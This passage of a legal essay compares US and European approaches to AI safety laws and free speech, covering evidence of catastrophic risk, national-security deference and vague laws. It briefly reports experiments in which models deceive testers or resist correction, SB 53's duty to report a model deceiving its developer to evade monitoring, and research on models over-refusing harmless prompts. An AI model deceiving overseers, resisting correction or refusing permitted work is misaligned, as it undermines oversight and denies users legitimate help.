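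Both rulings concern what a company may not say on a label. Compelled statements have an even weaker link to free expression. In *Gillberg v. Sweden* (2012), a professor had defied a court order to hand over research files on children with attention disorders. The Strasbourg court did not rule out that Article 10 includes a right to stay silent, but held that the article did not protect his refusal. Germany's Constitutional Court decided in 1997 that health warnings on cigarettes did not restrict manufacturers' freedom of opinion, since the packets attributed the warnings to European health ministers. The court reviewed the warnings as a limit on the freedom to carry on a trade and upheld them.

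A European company also gains less by calling a disclosure duty a speech restriction than a US company does. Since the 1930s, US courts have applied rational-basis review to ordinary economic regulation, so a First Amendment claim is often a business's only way to get a judge to examine a rule closely. The EU Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and property (Article 17), and limits on either must be proportionate. EU judges give legislators wide discretion on economic matters, but they ask what a rule achieves and what burdens it imposes.

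The closest European case to the dispute between recipe and ingredients label is *ABNA* (C-453/03, 2005). After the BSE crisis, the EU required animal feed producers to state the percentage of each ingredient on the label, within a margin of 15 per cent, and to give customers the exact composition on request. The Court of Justice upheld the duty to state approximate percentages. It struck down the duty to reveal exact composition because this would expose producers' formulas to customers who might copy them, and protecting health did not require it. The Court did not have to decide whether a list of ingredients is speech. Applied to training data, its reasoning would favour a summary of sources and count against a full inventory of datasets and their proportions. California's lawyers say AB 2013 makes roughly this distinction.

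Large platforms have made a similar argument against the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to assess risks to users and keep a public archive of the adverts they carry. Amazon challenged the Act's rules for very large platforms partly on free expression grounds, but the EU's General Court rejected the whole case in November 2025. The court treated the advertising archive mainly as a matter of business freedom and confidential information.

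Trade secret protection and business freedom thus give companies in Europe most of the protection that compelled speech doctrine gives them in the US, at least when a law requires them to disclose facts. They protect companies less well when a law requires opinions. Suppose a government made every AI company publish an assessment of whether its chatbot's answers on immigration were balanced. A US court would very probably strike that down, with *X Corp.* as the obvious precedent. In Europe, business freedom would be a poor defence because the assessment would reveal no trade secrets and take little effort to write. A developer there would have to rely on Article 10 or the Charter, and would first have to persuade judges that these protect a company's right not to give its view.

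## Proof of uncertain catastrophe and deference on national security

A government defending an AI safety law usually has to justify it by the risk of a disaster that has not happened. It can file test results, forecasts and reports of smaller incidents, and judges must decide whether that evidence is enough. In the US, the answer depends mainly on the level of scrutiny the court applies, so a ruling on whether the law is content-based also largely determines which side loses when experts disagree about the danger.

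### Causal proof and legislative prediction

In 2005, California banned the sale of violent video games to children. The Supreme Court struck down the ban by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, required the state to identify an "actual problem" and to show that limiting speech was "actually necessary" to solve it. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children. It relied on psychologists who had found slightly more aggression in children who played violent games, but its main expert accepted that Bugs Bunny cartoons had the same effect. Scalia wrote that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Justice Breyer, in dissent, attached long lists of studies and would have let the legislature choose between the experts.

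California had asked for the more forgiving approach of *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*. In 1992, Congress made cable companies carry local broadcast stations because it expected many stations would otherwise lose their audiences and close. The Court found the rule content-neutral in 1994 but sent the case back because the government had to show that the harm was "real, not merely conjectural". After 18 months of more fact-finding, the Court upheld the rule in 1997 by five votes to four. It asked only whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, so the prediction did not have to be right. Valeska treats the wording of the 1997 ruling as the general formula for intermediate scrutiny. In *Brown*, Scalia refused to extend *Turner*'s deference to a content-based law.

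An AI law could fall under either case. If judges saw compulsory security tests as content-neutral, a good record of test results might satisfy *Turner*. If they saw a duty to refuse questions about viruses as content-based, *Brown* would apply, even if the danger and the expert evidence were the same. *Brown*'s requirement of a causal link is hard to apply to catastrophes. Researchers could compare children who played violent games with children who didn't, but nobody can measure how often chatbots cause epidemics when none has. Still, nobody disputes that a deadly virus kills people, so the doubt is about whether a model makes an attack more likely.

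### The *Dennis* formula

US judges once used a formula for grave but unlikely harms. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Chief Justice Vinson's plurality opinion adopted appeals judge Learned Hand's test, which asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability", justified the limit on speech needed to avoid it. Hand had used similar reasoning in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, where he treated the owner as negligent for failing to take a precaution that cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability.

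The trouble with the formula is that the graver the feared evil, the less likely it has to be. Few things are graver than a violent revolution, so the plurality hardly examined whether a small party could start one. The Court retreated in *Yates v. United States* (1957), which distinguished urging people to act from teaching a doctrine. *Brandenburg* then required that lawless action be both imminent and likely, however serious it would be. The Court never formally overruled *Dennis*, and it used Hand's formula again in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), but that time it struck down an order barring reporters from publishing a murder suspect's confession before trial.

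A government that defended a limit on AI output by citing a one per cent chance of a pandemic would be making Hand's argument. Under strict scrutiny, judges can consider how grave the danger is when they decide whether the state's interest is compelling, but the state must still show that the limit is necessary.

### Alexy's weight formula

Robert Alexy's formula for the balancing step of proportionality also multiplies gravity by a measure of doubt, but it caps both. For a safety law that limits speech, it looks like this:

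> Relative weight = (interference with safety × abstract weight of safety × reliability of the evidence) ÷ (interference with speech × abstract weight of speech × reliability of the evidence)

- **Interference** is 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if severe. On the safety side, it measures the harm that would follow without the law.
- **Abstract weight** is how much the interest matters apart from the case. If judges rank safety and speech equally, the two weights cancel out.
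- **Reliability** is 1 if the evidence is firm, 1/2 if the claim is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false.

If the result is above 1, the safety law prevails. If it is below 1, speech prevails. A result of exactly 1 is a tie, and the judges leave the choice to the legislature. (Alexy usually puts the restricted right on top, which inverts the numbers but changes nothing else.)

Suppose a law makes models refuse a range of biology questions to prevent an engineered epidemic. The epidemic would be a severe harm (4), and the evidence that models make one more likely is weak (1/4). The law is a moderate limit on speech (2), and its effect is certain (1). The weight is 4 × 1/4 ÷ 2 = 0.5, so speech prevails. If better studies raise the reliability of the evidence to 1/2, the weight is 1.

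| Harm without the law | Evidence of the harm | Limit on speech | Relative weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (4) | Weak (1/4) | Moderate (2) | 0.5 | Speech prevails |
| Severe (4) | Plausible (1/2) | Moderate (2) | 1 | The legislature decides |
| Severe (4) | Firm (1) | Moderate (2) | 2 | The safety law prevails |
| Severe (4) | Weak (1/4) | Light (1) | 1 | The legislature decides |

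The last row shows that on the weakest evidence, even the worst harm can only tie with a light limit on speech, so a legislature that acts early has to choose a light limit. Exempting verified researchers might turn a moderate limit into a light one.

Expected-harm reasoning has no such cap. It multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, as Hand did. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify a good deal of censorship. If the true chance is one in a billion, there are eight expected deaths. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for an AI catastrophe, and anyone who counts future generations can make the loss as large as they like. Alexy's scale gives both versions the same score. But it also gives the same score to an attack that kills a few hundred people and one that kills everyone, which seems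 wrong if the evidence for both is equally good. Alexy describes a finer scale with nine grades, but it has a top grade too.

Reliability is also different from probability. Engineers may know precisely that a component fails once in 10,000 uses, while an expert's estimate that an AI disaster has a 50 per cent chance may be based on almost no evidence. The formula has no separate term for probability, so a judge must include it in one of the existing terms. Because the grades are so coarse, the result also depends on which labels the judge accepts. In the epidemic example, calling the speech limit light instead of moderate would turn a win for speech into a tie, so the formula is more useful for showing which judgement decided a case than for deciding one.

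### Precaution in EU law

Under the precautionary principle in EU law, authorities may take protective measures before scientific evidence establishes whether a risk is real or how serious it is. The EU treaties mention the principle in relation to the environment, and the courts have extended it to public health.

*Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (T-13/99, 2002) sets out how much evidence the precautionary principle requires. Farmers fed the antibiotic virginiamycin to healthy animals to make them grow faster. The EU withdrew its approval of the drug for this use because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, pointed out that nobody had proved this and that the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the ban. It said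 a measure cannot rest on conjecture or a "purely hypothetical" risk, but the authorities need not wait for proof. They must first commission as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and they may depart from their experts' advice if they give scientific reasons of comparable authority.

California lost in *Brown* because its studies were inconclusive, while the EU won in *Pfizer* on inconclusive studies because they amounted to more than speculation. But Pfizer was defending its business and property, and EU courts do not appear to have used the precautionary principle to uphold a limit on expression. A judge would probably want stronger evidence before restricting what people may read than before restricting animal feed. The European Commission's guidance from 2000 says that authorities should review precautionary measures as the science develops, so an AI law with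 no review requirement would be harder to defend as a precaution.

### What a government could file in 2026

To justify a law against a dangerous model capability, a government has to connect several claims, and its evidence is better for some than for others.

| What the government must show | Evidence it could file | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the dangerous thing | Tests by developers and officials, including working exploits | A test is easier than a real attack |
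| It adds to what people could do already | Trials that compare novices with and without the model | There are few such trials, and each new model dates them |
| Somebody would use it that way | Past attacks and intelligence reports | There is little public evidence outside cybercrime |
| The law would prevent some of the harm | Comparisons with other available models | Attackers will switch to a model the law doesn't reach |

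The case is strongest for cyberattacks. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and at first gave it only to selected infrastructure companies. A developer that withholds its own product as too dangerous cannot easily argue in court that the state's concern is unfounded, although companies also have a commercial reason to describe their models as powerful. There is also evidence of real misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few.

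Most evidence on biological weapons concerns the first two rows of the table. Tests can show that a model answers expert questions correctly or helps a novice plan laboratory work, but they end well before anyone makes a pathogen. Evidence on loss of human control consists largely of experiments in which models deceive their testers or resist correction. A judge who followed *Pfizer* could accept such experiments as more than conjecture. Under *Brown*, the government would have to explain why behaviour in a staged test shows an "actual problem".

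Stimson's paper would help a challenger with the last row. It cites an estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by six to nine months, and infers that an open model as capable as Mythos will be available within a year. It also argues that money would do more good if governments spent it on fixing software flaws faster, which a challenger could offer as a less restrictive alternative under strict scrutiny. The government could answer that a year's delay would give defenders the time they need to make those fixes, but this is a decent argument only for a temporary limit.

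### *Humanitarian Law Project* and *TikTok*

US judges may require much less proof when the government cites national security. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned the ban on material support for foreign terrorist organisations. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American group, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to settle disputes peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court accepted that the law restricted this teaching because of its content, but upheld the ban by six votes to three.

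The government had no evidence that lessons in peaceful petitioning had ever led to an attack. Chief Justice Roberts relied on findings by Congress and a State Department official's statement that any support helps a terrorist group, since it frees other resources for violence and lends the group legitimacy. He wrote that the government did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". Breyer objected that this reasoning would cover almost any help to a banned group, and wanted specific evidence about the speech at issue. Roberts read the ban as applying only to help given in coordination with a listed foreign group, so Americans could still praise the PKK independently.

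*Brown* came only a year later, and it gave California no such latitude. It is hard to find one standard of evidence that fits both rulings. The difference makes more sense given the justices' view that Congress and the president understand foreign threats better than judges do.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) extended this deference to a platform with 170 million American users. Congress feared that China would collect users' data and secretly manipulate what they saw, so it ordered TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to US app stores and hosting. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the government a week after hearing the case. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and it upheld the law based only on the data risk, a justification it considered content-neutral. Applying intermediate scrutiny, the Court accepted Congress's reasonable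 inference from substantial evidence that China might demand the data, even if China had not yet done so. The justices did not decide whether fear of manipulation could have justified the law.

A law against Chinese AI models could follow the same plan. Its drafters would stress the prompts that users send to servers in China and say little about the models' answers on Taiwan. Both precedents give less support to a law against an American developer that serves American users, because the threat in both cases came through a foreign organisation or government.

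### *RT France* and the margin of appreciation

European judges deferred to security claims in a case where US judges probably would not have. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned broadcasts by several Russian state outlets, including the French-language channel RT France. The channel sued, and the General Court upheld the ban in *RT France v. Council* (T-125/22, 2022).

Applying Article 52(1), the court found that the ban had a legal basis and respected the essence of free expression because it was temporary and reversible. It also found that the ban was meant to protect the EU's security and help end the war. The judges examined particular broadcasts and concluded that the channel had consistently supported Russia's account of the invasion. They found that milder measures, such as warning labels or a ban on certain programmes, would not have worked as well. They didn't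 ask for evidence that the broadcasts had changed anyone's mind. The EU has since renewed the ban repeatedly, which weakens the argument that it was temporary.

A US court would see the ban on RT as a rule aimed at a viewpoint. It would also have to address *Lamont*, which protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. The justices in *TikTok* avoided that issue by relying on concerns about data collection, which was not the problem with RT.

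The European Court of Human Rights gives states a wide but limited margin of appreciation on national security. In 1987, Dutch police seized copies of the weekly *Bluf!* because it contained a secret service report. The editors reprinted the issue overnight and sold about 2,500 copies in the streets of Amsterdam. The authorities later withdrew the issue from circulation, and the court ruled in 1995 that this violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights because the report was no longer secret. Article 15 also lets states suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Turkey invoked it after the attempted coup of 2016. In *Mehmet Hasan Altan v. Turkey* (2018), the court accepted that there was an emergency but ruled that detaining a journalist over his articles and broadcasts violated Article 10.

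### Anthropic's case against the Defense Department

The main US test of a security claim against an AI developer concerns the company's opinions, not its model's output. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused two days later.

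The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military, and told defence contractors to stop all business with it. As of September, no other American company had received that label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

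Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In both it claimed retaliation, arguing that the government had punished it for protected speech, but the courts disagreed with each other.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo. The government assumed in the memo that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, but later conceded that it could not and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining rationale was a lack of trust, which it blamed in the memo partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

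Lin found that the government had not shown it would have acted the same way without Anthropic's public criticism. Three days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had suggested declaring it essential to national defence, and just after the designation an official told Anthropic that a deal was very close. Lin called the risk of sabotage "undisputedly hypothetical". As an alternative, she applied the balancing test for the speech of public employees and contractors, which Valeska counts as a form of intermediate scrutiny. The government lost on that test too, because a ban across all agencies and a boycott by contractors went far beyond protecting against sabotage.

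On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the Defense Department. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy and that the designation harmed the company, but he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the designation (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on military AI for years and still won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Hegseth acted only after it refused the contract term. Katsas also thought the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing military work (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute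 did not authorise the designation, so she did not reach the speech claim.

Katsas's timeline shows that Anthropic's views alone had not provoked the department. It doesn't show whether the refusal or the public criticism did, because both culminated in the same week. Lin's evidence about how officials behaved before and after the designation is stronger, since people rarely seek a deal with a supplier they believe is a saboteur. The two rulings also covered different measures. The D.C. Circuit let the department keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin's order also struck down the ban across other agencies and the contractors' boycott.

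Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, written before either final ruling, proposes that judges treat these measures differently. They would defer to an operational judgement, such as which software the military uses, but would check the stated reason against the record when officials impose a punishment, such as a boycott. The designation itself is hard to classify because it is partly an operational judgement and partly a punishment.

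On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October. The journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, suspects that the June order against Fable and Mythos was further retaliation.

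### Whether security claims erase the difference

The two traditions are much closer on security claims. In *TikTok*, the justices accepted a prediction and let Congress choose the means, much as Strasbourg judges do within a wide margin of appreciation. The choice of tradition would also have mattered less than usual at the first step of Anthropic's claim, establishing why the government acted. In *Baka v. Hungary* (2016), the president of Hungary's Supreme Court lost his post after criticising the government's judicial reforms, and the Strasbourg court first had to decide whether his criticism was the reason. Once he had produced initial evidence of a link, the government had to prove another cause. Lin reasoned in much the same way in Anthropic's case.

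The two approaches still differ at the next step. Once Katsas decided that a contract dispute had caused the designation, the First Amendment claim ended, whether or not the measure was excessive. Under proportionality review, a court that found the designation was even partly a response to speech would ask why the department didn't simply stop buying Claude. Anthropic's lawyer made that point at the hearing in May, and the government's lawyer replied that the department had to act quickly (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). The question arose there because the procurement statute requires the department to consider less intrusive measures, a requirement that Congress could repeal, unlike a constitutional one.

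EU judges also check the facts behind a security measure more closely, at least on paper. In *Kadi* (C-584/10 P, 2013), the EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman suspected of financing terrorism. The Court of Justice held that at least one of the stated reasons must have a "sufficiently solid factual basis", and ruled for Kadi because the authorities had produced no evidence for any of them. If the EU blacklisted an AI company, it would have to show the judges some evidence, in confidence if necessary. The D.C. Circuit was less demanding. When it refused in April to suspend the designation, it contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

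Most binding US laws on frontier AI are state laws, which gain little from judicial deference on national security. In *Humanitarian Law Project* and *TikTok*, the Supreme Court deferred to Congress and the president because of their role in defence and foreign affairs. California has no such role, so if it defended SB 53 as protection against foreign hackers, it could not count on the same deference and would have to prove its case under the ordinary tests. Any country in the Convention system, by contrast, can invoke its own national security in Strasbourg.

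## Vague duties, overbroad laws and chilled speech

Even a state with good evidence of danger can lose in court because of how it worded its law. A vague law leaves people unsure what it forbids. For example, a rule against "irresponsible" answers about making nerve agents would be vague, though it would threaten little speech of value. An overbroad law forbids too much protected speech, even if its wording is clear, as with a rule that chatbots may never mention viruses. A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech because they fear a penalty.

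Judges worry about vague and overbroad laws mainly because such laws chill speech, but in the US a chilling effect is rarely enough by itself to win a case. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists argued that Army surveillance of protests discouraged people from taking part. The Supreme Court rejected their claim because they showed no specific harm beyond that discouragement.

### When a US law is too vague

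The vagueness rule comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, so it applies to all laws. Judges enforce it more strictly when a law affects speech. A law is too vague if people of ordinary intelligence have no reasonable opportunity to understand what it prohibits, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily.

In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit applied this test when *NetChoice v. Bonta* returned to the court. The case concerns the California children's law whose risk assessments the court had blocked in 2024. This time it also blocked the law's limits on using children's personal data and on manipulative designs ("dark patterns"). Those limits depended on whether something was "materially detrimental" to a child's "well-being" or in the "best interests of children".

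California gave extreme examples of harm, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser. The judges were more concerned about lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings, on which the statute gave no guidance. California also pointed out that family courts routinely use "best interests". The judges replied that a family court applies the phrase to one child after hearing evidence, whereas a company would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service. Some of the limits covered only harm that a company had "reason to know" about, but this did not help because the statute did not define the harm. An AI law that required developers to protect users' "well-being" without further guidance would have the same weakness.

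xAI has had less success with its vagueness claim against AB 2013. In the ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, Judge Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" is not "the picture of clarity" on its own, but thought the list of topics made it clear enough. xAI objected that the list is not exhaustive, and Bernal answered that a law can be clear without any list at all. The company also complained that the statute does not define "dataset", a word it had used with ease throughout its own complaint. It asked whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from others, but had not said that it has any. Bernal did not settle whether data used to "develop" a model differs from data used to "train" it, because that requires evidence of how the industry uses the words. The ruling is preliminary, so a fuller record could still change the result.

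### Overbreadth and *Hansen*

Helaman Hansen sold noncitizens "adult adoptions" that he falsely said would make them US citizens, and took nearly $2 million from more than 450 people. Prosecutors charged him under several laws, including a federal statute against encouraging or inducing people to enter or stay in the country illegally. Hansen argued that the government could not apply this statute to anyone because it also punished protected speech, such as a minister's welcome to undocumented members of a congregation. He did not argue that the First Amendment protected his own fraud.

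A litigant normally has to rely on his own rights, and can have a whole law struck down only by showing that it has no valid application. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Hansen* (2023) explains that overbreadth doctrine relaxes both rules because a law may scare other people into silence, depriving the public of what they would have said. The challenger must show, with realistic examples, that the law prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate applications, and the ratio must be lopsided.

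Hansen lost 7–2. Justice Barrett read "encourages or induces" in a narrow criminal law sense, as deliberately soliciting or assisting a particular illegal act, which would not cover the minister. Hansen also could not name any prosecution for protected speech in 70 years. Justice Jackson, in a dissent quoted in Ballotpedia's *United States v. Hansen*, accused the majority of rewriting the statute to avoid striking it down. A narrow reading may also do little to reassure people who know the statute's words but not the Court's opinion. Justice Thomas joined the majority but would go further against challengers, because he thinks overbreadth doctrine has no basis in the First Amendment's text or history.

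The Court could likewise uphold a federal AI law by reading it narrowly. This is harder with state laws, because only a state's own courts can finally settle what its statutes mean. A federal judge can read a state law narrowly only if its wording readily allows it.

### Comparing lawful and unlawful applications

Under *Moody*, a developer that wants a whole law struck down must also establish everything the law regulates, then weigh the unconstitutional applications against the rest. The U.S. Supreme Court faulted the lower courts in that case for considering little beyond Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The justices wanted to know whether the Florida and Texas laws also affected Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy and payments on Venmo. For an AI law, the regulated products might include companion bots, coding agents and software that drafts medical notes.

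In its 2026 case, NetChoice argued that California's definition of covered businesses made the whole children's law unconstitutional. It lost that argument because it had not listed the businesses the definition covers. The Ninth Circuit had acknowledged in an earlier case that this showing might be "unrealistic", but still required it. NetChoice won on vagueness without a list, because the unclear terms were in the restrictions themselves. A developer attacking a badly drafted law may therefore do better to call it vague than overbroad. The developer can also challenge only the law's application to itself, as xAI did with AB 2013. That takes less evidence, but a win may not help anyone else.

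### Foreseeability in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights considers complaints about unclear wording at the first step of its test, when it decides whether a limit is "prescribed by law". The leading case is *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979). The newspaper planned an article about the testing of thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects, while families were still suing Distillers, the company that had sold it in Britain. The House of Lords stopped the article as contempt of court because it prejudged the issues in those cases. The newspaper complained that the rule against prejudgment was new.

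The European Court of Human Rights held that a law must be accessible, and precise enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, with legal advice if necessary. It accepted that many laws are unavoidably vague because they have to keep up with changing circumstances. The judges had some doubts about how precisely English courts had stated the prejudgment rule, but thought the newspaper could have foreseen the risk. Its editor had received legal advice that this article was different from earlier ones. The newspaper still won, by 11 votes to 9, because the court found that the injunction was not necessary in a democratic society.

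A law can pass the foreseeability test even if people need legal advice to understand it, which helps governments, especially against an AI company with a large legal department. But governments sometimes fail the test, as Poland did in *Gaweda v Poland* (2002). Polish courts had refused to register two magazines because they thought the titles conflicted with reality. One title called Germany a thousand-year-old enemy of Poland. The Strasbourg court found a violation because the registration rules had not made such a refusal foreseeable. An AI licensing law with equally vague grounds for refusal would be vulnerable for the same reason.

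Guidance can clarify an open term in a law if people can read it, but it cannot create a duty. The European Court of Human Rights' *Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1983) concerned prisoners' letters, which officials stopped under published rules and unpublished instructions. The court held that a law giving officials discretion must indicate the scope of that discretion, though the details can be elsewhere. It took the instructions into account only as far as prisoners knew their contents. In Poland's copyright case, the EU Court of Justice similarly said that legislation must itself define the scope of a limit on rights, but it accepted the open phrase "best efforts", partly because the phrase left platforms free to choose their methods.

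European law has no close counterpart to Hansen's claim. The *Sunday Times* complained that contempt law as a whole was overbroad, but the court considered only the injunction, because the body that then screened applications had admitted only that issue. More generally, only a "victim" can bring a case to Strasbourg. People who must change their behaviour or risk prosecution can qualify, but they must complain about the law's effect on themselves. In Strasbourg, Hansen could have argued that his own conviction was unjustified, but not that the statute threatened ministers. Judges there instead consider a law's breadth when they assess whether the limit on the applicant was necessary.

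Some national courts can review a law before anyone applies it. In 2020, at the request of a group of senators, France's Constitutional Council struck down a duty on platforms to remove manifestly illegal hate speech within 24 hours. It reasoned that the short deadline and a fine of up to €250,000, even for a first failure, would encourage platforms to remove lawful posts.

### "Catastrophic risk", "systemic risk" and "reasonable"

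SB 53 defines its main term in some detail. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" requires more than a given number of casualties or amount of damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
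- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information already available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This is far more specific than "materially detrimental". The least clear words are "foreseeable and material", because the statute does not specify how likely a disaster must be. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts them with the then-current version of New York's RAISE bill, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

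That uncertainty matters more for SB 53's incident reports than for its safety frameworks, where it matters little because each company defines its own risk thresholds. A developer must report that a model deceived it to get around monitoring, but only if the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Two competent engineers could easily disagree about whether it did, so this reporting duty is probably the best target in SB 53 for a vagueness claim.

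The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" more loosely. The risk must come from "high-impact capabilities" and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through negative effects on such things as health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online guide to the definitions, defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity but sets no minimum for either.

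A US judge might well find these definitions too vague if a fine depended on them alone. In Europe, the Code of Practice's list of four risks makes the duty clearer, and the Commission has published guidelines on which models the Act covers. Those guidelines are not binding but reflect the Commission's interpretation, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre. Under *Silver*, these documents probably make the duty clear enough for the four listed risks. A fine over a risk they barely mention would be much harder to defend.

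Both traditions generally accept duties to take "reasonable" measures. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), Justice Holmes rejected a vagueness attack on antitrust law, reasoning that the law often punishes people for misjudging a question of degree. But a familiar phrase can become vague in a new setting, as the ruling on children's "best interests" shows. Published safety frameworks and industry standards give "reasonable" testing some meaning, but what counts as a "reasonable" answer to a political question is much less clear.

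### Fines and over-refusal

FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) argues that vague rules lead developers to suppress lawful outputs, but offers no data. Suppose an answer earns a developer one cent and an unlawful answer could cost $500,000, the maximum in Minnesota's nudification law. Refusing is the better financial choice whenever the chance of the fine is greater than 0.01 ÷ 500,000, or one in 50 million. Most answers carry no real chance of a fine under a clear law, but a judge might read a vague law in an unexpected way, which raises the chance above that threshold for many more answers. Competition gives developers a reason to answer, since users may leave a model that keeps refusing.

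Some experimental evidence suggests that liability makes companies remove too much content. In 2011, the researcher Rishabh Dara sent deliberately flawed takedown notices to seven online companies in India, where new rules exposed them to liability if they ignored valid notices. Six removed more than they had to. (India's Supreme Court later narrowed the rules in *Shreya Singhal*.) The sample was small, but the study tested actual behavior rather than asking companies what they would do.

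People also hold back from reading lawful material. Jonathon Penney (2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance became news. Views fell by roughly 20 per cent, although reading the articles was legal throughout. The comparison cannot rule out every other cause of the drop.

AI models have also refused many harmless requests without any legal duty to do so. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). With its original instructions, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright and partly refused about another 22 per cent. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) compared at least 25 models and found that those that refused harmful prompts more often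 also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9.

Those models are now old, and newer filters can be more precise. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that filters aimed at weapons questions cut the success rate of simulated attempts to bypass a model's safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, while refusals in ordinary use rose by only 0.38 percentage points. This suggests that a narrow legal duty would block far fewer lawful answers than a general duty to be safe. No published study appears to have compared a model's refusals before and after an AI law took effect, though it would be simple to run the same prompts both times.

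SB 53 could also chill companies' own speech, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* suggests that companies may find it safer to avoid the subject. Legislators reduced that danger by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. A fine of that size is unlikely to silence a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and such a company has to publish its risk assessments anyway.

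European judges can uphold a duty and reject only the penalty. In *Cumpănă and Mazăre v. Romania* (2004), the Strasbourg court accepted two journalists' defamation convictions but held that their prison sentences violated Article 10 because they would deter others from speaking. US judges more often address chilling by requiring proof of a guilty state of mind, as in *Counterman*.

### Precise thresholds or open standards

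A numerical threshold, such as SB 53's 10^26 operations, gives the clearest notice of which models a law covers. But as training methods improve, smaller models can do what only larger ones could before, so a fixed threshold starts to miss dangerous models and may still cover harmless ones.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, considering, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. Only the legislature can make the changes. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. That would have been faster, but the official who enforces the law would also have decided whom it covers. In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself unless the Parliament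 or the member states object.

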